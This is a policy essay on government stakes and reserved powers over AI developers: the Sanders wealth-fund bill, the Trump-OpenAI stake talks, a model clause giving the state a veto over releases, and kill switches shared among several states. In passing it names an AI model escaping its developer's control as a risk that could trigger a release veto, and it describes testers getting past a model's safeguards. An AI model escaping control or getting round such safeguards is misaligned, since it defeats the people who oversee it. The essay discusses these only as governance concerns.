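Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and estimates that a 5% annual payout, or $350 billion, could give every American more than $1,000 a year (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends. Since private investors would own the other half of the companies, total dividends would need to be about $700 billion a year. OpenAI could not contribute soon, since its internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

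In a June survey reported by Fortune (2026), about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. But according to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though a senator could reintroduce it.

### What Trump and OpenAI discussed

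In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. In April 2026 the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI. Altman also met Senator Sanders soon after Sanders announced his plan, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported.

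On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said. He did not say how large the stakes would be or mention voting rights. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred equity to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware.

Reports emerged in July that Altman had suggested all leading American developers put 5% of their shares into a national fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from the state's oil wealth. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* put OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion, based on its March valuation. That is roughly $125 for each American, and a 5% annual payout would give each person about $6 a year.

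The talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. On 1 October Trump still sounded undecided about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, telling TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

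### Sharing profits or gaining control

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, an evaluation published by the legal site Lawfare, Wu (2026) asks which ownership mechanisms redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. The distinction is useful because a stake can do one without the other.

| Proposal | Size | Votes | Board seats | Holder | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill, June | 50% of each class of shares | Half | As many as the votes can win | Public fund run by a seven-member commission | Payments to the public and influence over companies |
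| Trump's remarks, June to October | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The government or the public | Making the public a partner in AI |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund, April | Not specified | None reported | None reported | Public fund | A share of AI-driven growth for every citizen |
| Altman's reported proposal, July | 5% of each leading developer | None reported | None reported | National fund | Dividends or investment accounts for households |
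| Anthropic's proposal | Not specified | None reported | None reported | National sovereign wealth funds | Sharing wealth and influencing the industry |

Anthropic proposes more ambitious oversight than OpenAI does. The Sanders bill quotes Anthropic as wanting a fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as distribute wealth, but the quotation does not specify any decision the fund could block.

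Only the Sanders bill contains detailed rules for using the public's votes, but it would give the commission no direct veto over a model's release. The commission would have to elect directors, who could block a release only if the question reached the board and they won the vote. That process might be too slow if managers could release a model without asking the board.

### How Washington delayed GPT-5.6 without a stake

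The US government can influence a release without owning shares. The 5% proposal became public days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June asking developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. In July, however, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, Axios reported. Altman complained that the process was not quite "optimal".

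A company may accept a voluntary delay because it wants government contracts or fears stricter rules. U.S. Steel similarly backed down after a phone call from the commerce secretary, although in that case the government had a legal veto. The government had no comparable right as a shareholder at OpenAI.

The GPT-5.6 delay is good evidence that officials can postpone a release, but weaker evidence that they could prevent one, because a developer loses much less by waiting a few weeks than by abandoning a model. A company with more to lose, or a worse relationship with the White House, might refuse.

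A 5% stake without special rights would not have given the government any more power over GPT-5.6, but it might have made officials keener to approve the model. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the developers may want insurance against regulation. Altman had raised the idea the year before, so it did not originate with the delay, but the delay may have given him another reason to pursue it.

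### Would a shareholder government regulate less?

If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a government that owned 5% of the company would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, and one that owned 50% would lose $42.6 billion. The prospect of such losses could make officials hesitate to impose the rule.

Governments already have a financial interest in profitable companies because they tax them. The US federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so a company that makes $100 in taxable profit and pays the full rate has $79 left for its shareholders. The 5% stake in Altman's proposal would entitle the government to about $4 of that, on top of the $21 in tax. The 50% stake in Sanders's proposal would entitle it to $39.50, almost tripling its total claim. By this measure, the conflict of interest is modest under Altman's proposal but serious under Sanders's.

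The political effect could be large relative to the sums involved, because shares have a visible price. Axios mentions that the government might put AI shares into Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Millions of parents could then see their children's savings fall on the day a regulator blocked a model.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author make a broader version of this objection in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They argue that large public stakes are more likely to give companies influence over the government than the reverse. Their main example is Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener. They add that Norway's dependence on the industry has held back its climate policy. This is plausible, but Norway also taxes oil production heavily and owns shares in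 its oil fields, so it would depend on oil even if the fund sold those stakes.

They propose taxing AI companies to share the profits, and pursuing AI in the public interest separately. Several Democrats have also proposed taxes that do not involve shares. Senator Ron Wyden wants to change how the government taxes AI data centres and add an excise tax, while Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on the data centres' energy use, according to Fortune (2026). Such taxes can raise money from a developer that has no profits yet. Shares would be better if AI companies become far more valuable, because the value of the public's stake would grow without Congress raising taxes.

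### Would state ownership hold AI back?

R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that government stakes in technology companies lead to stagnation and favouritism. It relies mainly on three European cases:

- **Deutsche Telekom.** The German state kept a large stake after privatisation, and the company protected its old copper network while other countries moved ahead in broadband.
- **Airbus.** The A380 airliner was more than two years late after a production crisis in 2006, and French and German leaders negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs.
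- **Renault.** France bought extra shares in 2015 to defeat the board's plan to keep one vote per share.

The Airbus case is the most convincing because it shows political leaders bargaining over a decision that managers would normally make. But R Street accepts that Airbus still became Boeing's main rival. The Deutsche Telekom case is weaker because it lacks a comparison with privately owned phone companies, which also have reasons to protect old networks. R Street sees "direct, limitless political control" at Renault, although France eventually accepted a cap on its votes for most routine decisions.

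R Street's stronger argument is that AI differs from cars and aircraft because people use it to learn about the world, so a government with influence over a developer could try to change its models' answers about politics. The concern is realistic, since China's special stake in a ByteDance subsidiary lets the state's director block the choice of chief censor. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned that nationalising AI could lead to Chinese-style social control. Sanders's commission would have far more scope for such interference than a fund with a 5% stake and no votes.

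Favouritism is a risk even with a small stake. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that a government with shares in the leading companies may protect them from competitors. Altman's plan to include all the leading developers would reduce the temptation to favour one of them, but could give the government a reason to favour the group over a start-up. The concern is becoming more practical as the government takes stakes in more companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) puts the number at 40 by November 2026, up from about 20 in June.

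### The case for a passive fund

A passive fund could avoid some of these problems by holding shares without using them to influence the companies. The law could also let ministers spend the fund's income only on purposes that Congress had approved. Tech Policy Press presents a "transparent, non-controlling claim" as a possible bargain in which the public shares the gains and the companies gain legitimacy. It also warns that giving up a small stake may cost a company less than strict regulation or a break-up.

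Supporters of public ownership think Congress can manage the risks. The legal scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah argues that a stake created by Congress would be more accountable and transparent, and subject to conflict-of-interest rules, according to TaxProf Blog (2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who developed an equity tax proposal, cite public pension funds and the wealth funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents. These are good precedents for a government owning shares, but weaker ones for taking shares from companies. Norway built its fund from oil revenue, and Canada's pension fund invests contributions from workers and employers, the Hoover Institution notes.

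Some supporters would object to making the fund passive. An article for the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, praises the Sanders plan partly because it would give the public a voice in companies' most important choices, which a passive fund would not do. I think giving up that voice is reasonable if Congress also passes a law on dangerous models, since such a law could cover every developer and would not depend on who sat on each board. Without such a law, a passive fund would pay the public when AI companies did well but do nothing to make their models safer.

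### How other countries compare

China is the closest foreign comparison. Ma (2026) argues in *Trump is Taking a Page Out of China's Sovereign AI Playbook* that the US and Chinese governments are both moving from regulating AI to taking part in the industry. But state investors in DeepSeek put in new money and got little formal control, whereas Sanders's proposal would have the US government take half of each company without paying and use its votes.

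In Britain, Tom Tugendhat proposed that the state take a blocking minority and a golden share in the chip designer Arm. He aimed to keep influence over a strategic company rather than to pay dividends to the public, and his proposal would have given the state far more control than the 5% stake Altman proposed.

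## How could a state hold reserved powers over an AGI developer?

A state could write some powers into a developer's charter through a special share, but it would need a law for the most urgent ones. A share is better suited to stopping the company from being sold or a safety body from being abolished, which take formal steps that a court can undo, than to dealing with a copied model or an emergency. The biggest danger is that a leader could use the same powers to take over the technology, so the state should divide them among several people.

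Outright nationalisation is one alternative, but *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might control AI developers, calls it legally, politically and practically unlikely. It predicts that the government will add controls one at a time, as national security seems to require. If the government published a list of its reserved powers, companies would at least know in advance where that process would stop.

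### Which decisions could the state reserve?

The table covers seven decisions. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. A licence here means official permission to train or release certain models.

| Decision | Special share | Contract | Licence | Statute | Where control could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
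| Sale of the company | Can block | Can end if the owner changes | Can lapse if the owner changes | Can block, as investment screening does | A buyer hires the staff or licenses the models instead |
| Transfer of model weights | Can block, if its terms cover copies and licences | Can set storage and access rules | Can require strong security | Can ban and punish transfers | Someone steals a copy |
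| Training run above a threshold | Can block | Only runs the state funds or hosts | Can require permission first | Can set a limit for every developer | Better methods get the same result from a smaller run |
| Release of a model | Can block | Only versions sold to the state | Can require tests and permission | Can ban dangerous releases | The company uses the model internally first |
| Military use | Can block sales to other armed forces | Can set terms for the state's own use | Can limit who may buy | Can bind the state's own forces | The state ignores limits on itself |
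| Removal of a safety body | Can lock the body into the charter | Can require the company to keep it | Can make it a condition | Can require one at every developer | The body survives without staff or access |
| Emergency halt | None, unless the share carries a power to give orders | Can require a shutdown on request | The state can suspend it | Can order a halt and punish refusal | Copies keep running elsewhere |

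A government-appointed director would have only one vote on any of these decisions that reached the board, so would be more useful for warning the government early than for blocking a decision.

The limits of a special share are clearest when model weights are transferred. A charter like U.S. Steel's can make an unapproved transfer void, but no court can ensure that a foreign government deletes every copy it has made. The state therefore needs security rules that prevent the transfer, and inspectors to check that the developer follows them.

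Military use is hard to limit through a reserved power because the state itself is the likely user. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) expects a government to want full access to the best systems its domestic companies can produce. He notes that the US government can already use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept and prioritise its orders. A defence ministry with a veto over military use would be unlikely to veto its own use, so limits on the state's own forces have to come from a statute.

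### Adding a government share to an existing company

Anthropic and OpenAI already separate control from profit, though no government holds the controlling rights. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a single Class T share, which elects a majority of the board but has no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the seven founders has a single Class F share, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Class F ends once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days, whereas Class T has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the stock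 but can appoint the whole board, according to Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*

The simplest way to create a government share is for the company to offer one, as the shipbuilder Austal did in Australia. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created its Class T shares by amending its charter at the end of a funding round. It could add a government share in much the same way. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the board proposes a charter amendment and shareholders vote on it. The trust elects most of the board and the founders control most of the votes, so together they could probably create the share even if every public shareholder objected.

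Delaware law can give a class of shares a separate vote on changes that harm its rights. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also set a special voting threshold for changing the trust's powers before the company went public. A government share that took powers away from the trust might therefore be harder to create than one that only added a veto. OpenAI's foundation could appoint directors who favoured a government share, but with 26% of the stock it might need other shareholders to approve the amendment creating it.

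Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press, after applying to list its shares on Nasdaq, so it must also follow listing rules. Nasdaq forbids companies to reduce public shareholders' voting rights "disparately", by issuing new shares or otherwise. A similar rule at another exchange, NYSE American, gives capped votes, votes that increase over time and new super-voting stock as examples, according to Securities Law Blog's *Nasdaq And NYSE MKT Voting Rights Rules* (2019). A new government share with 20% of Anthropic's votes would probably break the Nasdaq rule. A share with no votes and a veto over a few named decisions looks safer, though shareholders could still complain that it made their votes worth less. Class F probably avoided the problem because Anthropic arranged it before going public.

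A government could also ask for the share in return for help. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentions computing power, energy, chips and defence contracts among the things AI companies may want from states. Help with power supplies or building permits might be worth more to Anthropic, for example, than a grant. The company had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, by Mowshowitz's count, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

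If a developer wants nothing from the government, Congress would have to pass a law. The law could require every large developer to issue a special share, but shareholders might then sue for compensation, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. If investors thought the veto made Anthropic 1% less valuable, they would lose $14 billion at the company's $1.4 trillion target valuation, which is more than enough to justify a lawsuit. A licensing law carries less legal risk, because courts do not usually treat a limit on what a business may do as a seizure of the business.

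A licensing law would also cover new developers from their first large training run, with no need to amend their charters. The best combination is probably a licence that governs training, release and emergency halts, and a special share that protects against a sale or the removal of a safety body.

### A model clause for releases

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for government control of model releases. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. According to Khan (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan that is also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic proposed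 tests like those for aircraft and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

The following clause is closer to Anthropic's plan but limits the government more tightly. It could go in a company's charter or in a licence.

1. The company must not release a covered model without the commerce secretary's written consent. A release by a subsidiary, partner or licensee counts as a release by the company.
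2. A model is covered if tests by the company or CAISI show that, without safeguards, it could help a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a major cyberattack with little human help, or escape its developer's control.
3. The secretary holds this power and cannot transfer it. The secretary may refuse consent only if CAISI's director finds in writing that the release would create a serious risk of one of those three harms.
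4. The company must give CAISI its test results, its safety plan and access to the model. CAISI may place two staff at the company from the start of training.
5. The secretary must decide within 21 days of receiving this material and may extend the deadline once, by 14 days. If the secretary misses it, the company may offer the model on its own servers but may not publish the weights.
6. A refusal must name the harm, summarise the evidence and say what change would secure consent. The secretary may not refuse because of the model's political answers or to help a competitor.
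7. The company may appeal to a federal appeals court, which must rule within 14 days. The refusal stands until then.
8. A refusal lapses after 90 days unless the secretary and CAISI renew it on fresh evidence. The whole clause lapses after five years unless Congress renews it. Until then, the company may change it only with the secretary's consent.

A charter could not do all of this alone. Congress would have to pass a law to give the appeals court its role and to make the secretary meet the deadlines.

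The defined harms, deadlines, written reasons and court review resemble the features that helped Belgium's energy vetoes survive a challenge in the EU's court. Point 5 has different rules for servers and weights because the company can correct a mistake by withdrawing a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### How a disputed release would work

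Suppose a developer submits a new model on 1 March. CAISI's staff have been at the company for months and already know that the model can break into poorly protected computer networks. The company says its safeguards stop customers from using it for that.

CAISI tries to get round the safeguards 200 times and succeeds 12 times, or 6%. Attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 6% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the safeguards failed once in a thousand attempts, that chance would be about 5%.

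On 20 March, two days before the deadline, CAISI's director finds a serious risk of a major cyberattack. The secretary refuses consent and tells the company it can either bring the failure rate down to one in a thousand or limit the model to approved security firms.

The company appeals on 23 March, so the court must rule by 6 April. Its best argument is that a rival already sells a model nearly as good at breaking into networks, so blocking this one would prevent very little harm. The judges have to decide whether CAISI's evidence supports its finding, including the finding that this release would add a serious risk, but they do not have to decide how dangerous the model is. If CAISI never tested the rival's model, the company has a good chance of winning.

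If the company loses, it can release the model to the approved firms while it improves the safeguards. Developers have already done this voluntarily. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Anthropic set a precedent for controlled releases when it gave its Mythos model only to selected partners responsible for critical software. If the company does nothing, the refusal lapses on 18 June unless the secretary and CAISI renew it.

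If CAISI instead had too few staff to finish its tests, the extended deadline would pass on 5 April and the company could then offer the model on its servers. The government would have lost its veto, although the weights would stay private. A stricter clause could treat a missed deadline as a refusal, but then an official could block a model indefinitely without giving a reason or facing a judge.

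The company might also release the model without the government's consent. A fine might deter it, and the government could make it withdraw a model from its servers. But if the company had published the weights, no penalty would undo the release.

### Could officials act quickly and competently?

Bostrom argues that ordinary regulation could not keep up if AI capabilities rose very quickly. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulations. He suggests an oversight board, government representatives inside the company, or regular meetings with a government task force. The model clause puts government representatives inside the company so that officials can start testing long before the 21 days begin.

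That helps with releases but not with what the company does internally. A developer could use an unreleased model to design a better one, and that model to design the next, before the secretary had finished reading the first report. OpenAI already sees early signs of AI speeding up its own development. A state worried about this would need the power to halt work within hours. For example, the senior official at the company could order a 72-hour pause, which would lapse unless a court extended it. A mistaken order would delay the developer's work by three days.

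Lack of expertise is harder to fix. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, and OpenAI's plan relies on CAISI to develop the methods later. Khan also argues that testing requirements are only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. Officials who cannot assess a model may approve everything or refuse whatever worries them.

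But the government would have to supervise only a few companies. Khan counts roughly five leading developers and suggests that government testing could be faster than building a network of private assessors, and more independent. OpenAI recommends flexible hiring rules, competitive pay and secure computers for classified tests. These ideas could work, but the government should recruit the testers before it starts using the veto.

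### Could the company move its work elsewhere?

A veto over one company's releases would achieve little if a sister company could release the same model, so the model clause also covers subsidiaries, partners and licensees. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) argues that regulation should address the risks from a developer's activities as a whole. It mentions the handling of secret algorithms and the risk that insiders sabotage safety systems, neither of which a rule about individual models would cover.

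Reserved powers are harder to enforce abroad. The state can threaten a developer's domestic business and restrict its exports of model weights, but it cannot easily inspect a data centre in another country. Engineers can also take their knowledge to a company that has no golden share. A law that covers every domestic developer removes one reason to leave, but only an agreement between governments could cover foreign ones.

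Bostrom proposes making an AGI developer harder for any one government to control by spreading its data centres across several countries and perhaps keeping some intellectual property abroad. The US government could not then easily confiscate everything, which would reassure foreign investors but also make an emergency halt less reliable. A state that keeps complete control in an emergency cannot also convince investors that it could never seize the company.

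### Could a leader use these powers to seize control?

Bostrom notes that AGI could lend itself to coups because it would allow widespread automation of intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military force. A ruler who now needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials might need far fewer people. Bostrom is also sceptical that a secret government project would remain under democratic control, since only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

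A veto is safer than ownership in this respect because it lets a leader stop a model but not use one. But that power could become dangerous if the leader used it selectively. Suppose three developers are equally close to AGI, and the president halts two of them for six months. The third, run by a political ally, gets a decisive lead without the government giving it an order. Any halt longer than a few days should therefore apply to every developer with similar capabilities, unless a court accepts evidence that one company is uniquely dangerous.

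The model clause requires two officials to sign a refusal, but this offers limited protection because both serve under the president, who could dismiss a CAISI director for not signing. The court and the expiry dates are stronger safeguards, since a president cannot renew the clause without Congress. Congress can pass a law under which the powers expire, but it cannot reserve the right to overturn each decision by a vote of one chamber, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such vetoes are unconstitutional.

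Concentrating control in a few shares can also make a company easier to seize. Porcaro argues that a government could choose Anthropic's whole board by seizing only its Class T and Class F shares. Neither class has any claim on profits, so the government might owe far less in compensation than the company is worth. A court would probably put some price on control, though, and it might reject the seizure altogether. Shareholders could also argue that the president needed approval from Congress, since the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without it in 1952. But in an emergency, a government might seize the shares anyway and fight the lawsuits later.

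Porcaro's scenario does not depend on the government already having a special share, so refusing to create one would not prevent a seizure. A law banning the government from acquiring control of a developer would help. The R Street Institute, the think tank that opposes government stakes in technology companies, also rejects milder forms of control. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, it argues that "hard" and "soft" nationalisation share the dangerous premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. This objection is stronger against equity stakes than against a narrow safety veto, which leaves companies free to compete on everything else.

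### Sharing the powers between states

Several governments could hold the powers jointly, so that no single leader controlled the technology. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative proposal from the research organisation Forethought, describes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The project's nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies to develop AGI and would ban the most advanced training runs outside the project.

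The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block a major decision alone, and so could any four of the other founders. The weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

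Forethought would also give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres, mainly to stop the United States from taking over the project. If any one country could use them alone, the project might stop often. For example, if each country independently had a 5% chance each year of halting the project for selfish reasons, the chance that at least one would halt it in a given year would be 37%.

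In Bostrom's more flexible design, each country would hold a cryptographic key and send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would run as long as enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the computers. On the same assumptions, the chance of a selfish halt would fall to about one in a million. The real figure would be higher because governments influence each other, but still far below 37%.

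The drawback is that six governments would also have to agree in a real emergency, perhaps within hours. A better rule might let any two countries stop the project for three days and require six to keep it stopped. Publishing the weights should need broad agreement from the start, because waiting does relatively little harm and nobody can undo publication.

Bostrom's keys protect a private company and its foreign investors from the company's home government, whereas a golden share protects the state from the company's decisions. The same technology could be used for either purpose, depending on who holds the keys and what the agreement allows them to do.

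Airbus avoided giving several states a veto over the whole company by putting sensitive work into separate national companies. Separating sensitive work would be difficult with AGI, because the same model could design drugs and plan cyberattacks. Governments could each have rights over data centres on their own territory, but they would need to agree on who may copy or release the model.

Getting the United States to share its power would be the hardest part. Forethought argues that other countries could offer money, talent and secure supplies of chips, or threaten to withhold the machines needed to make them, and that these threats would be more credible if governments believed AGI was close. Bostrom doubts that the United States, China and other leading countries would give up their own projects for a joint one, and warns that a joint project could be slow to set up and hard to protect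 from spies. He prefers private companies with shareholders from many countries, which would give foreign governments some votes without asking the United States to hand over control.

A smaller agreement could initially let allied governments send observers to the tests and receive the same safety reports as the US government, without the power to block a release. An American president could still misuse the technology, but the preparations would be harder to hide. Allies could gain vetoes later, though a veto over an American developer might count as foreign control and so need clearance from CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment.
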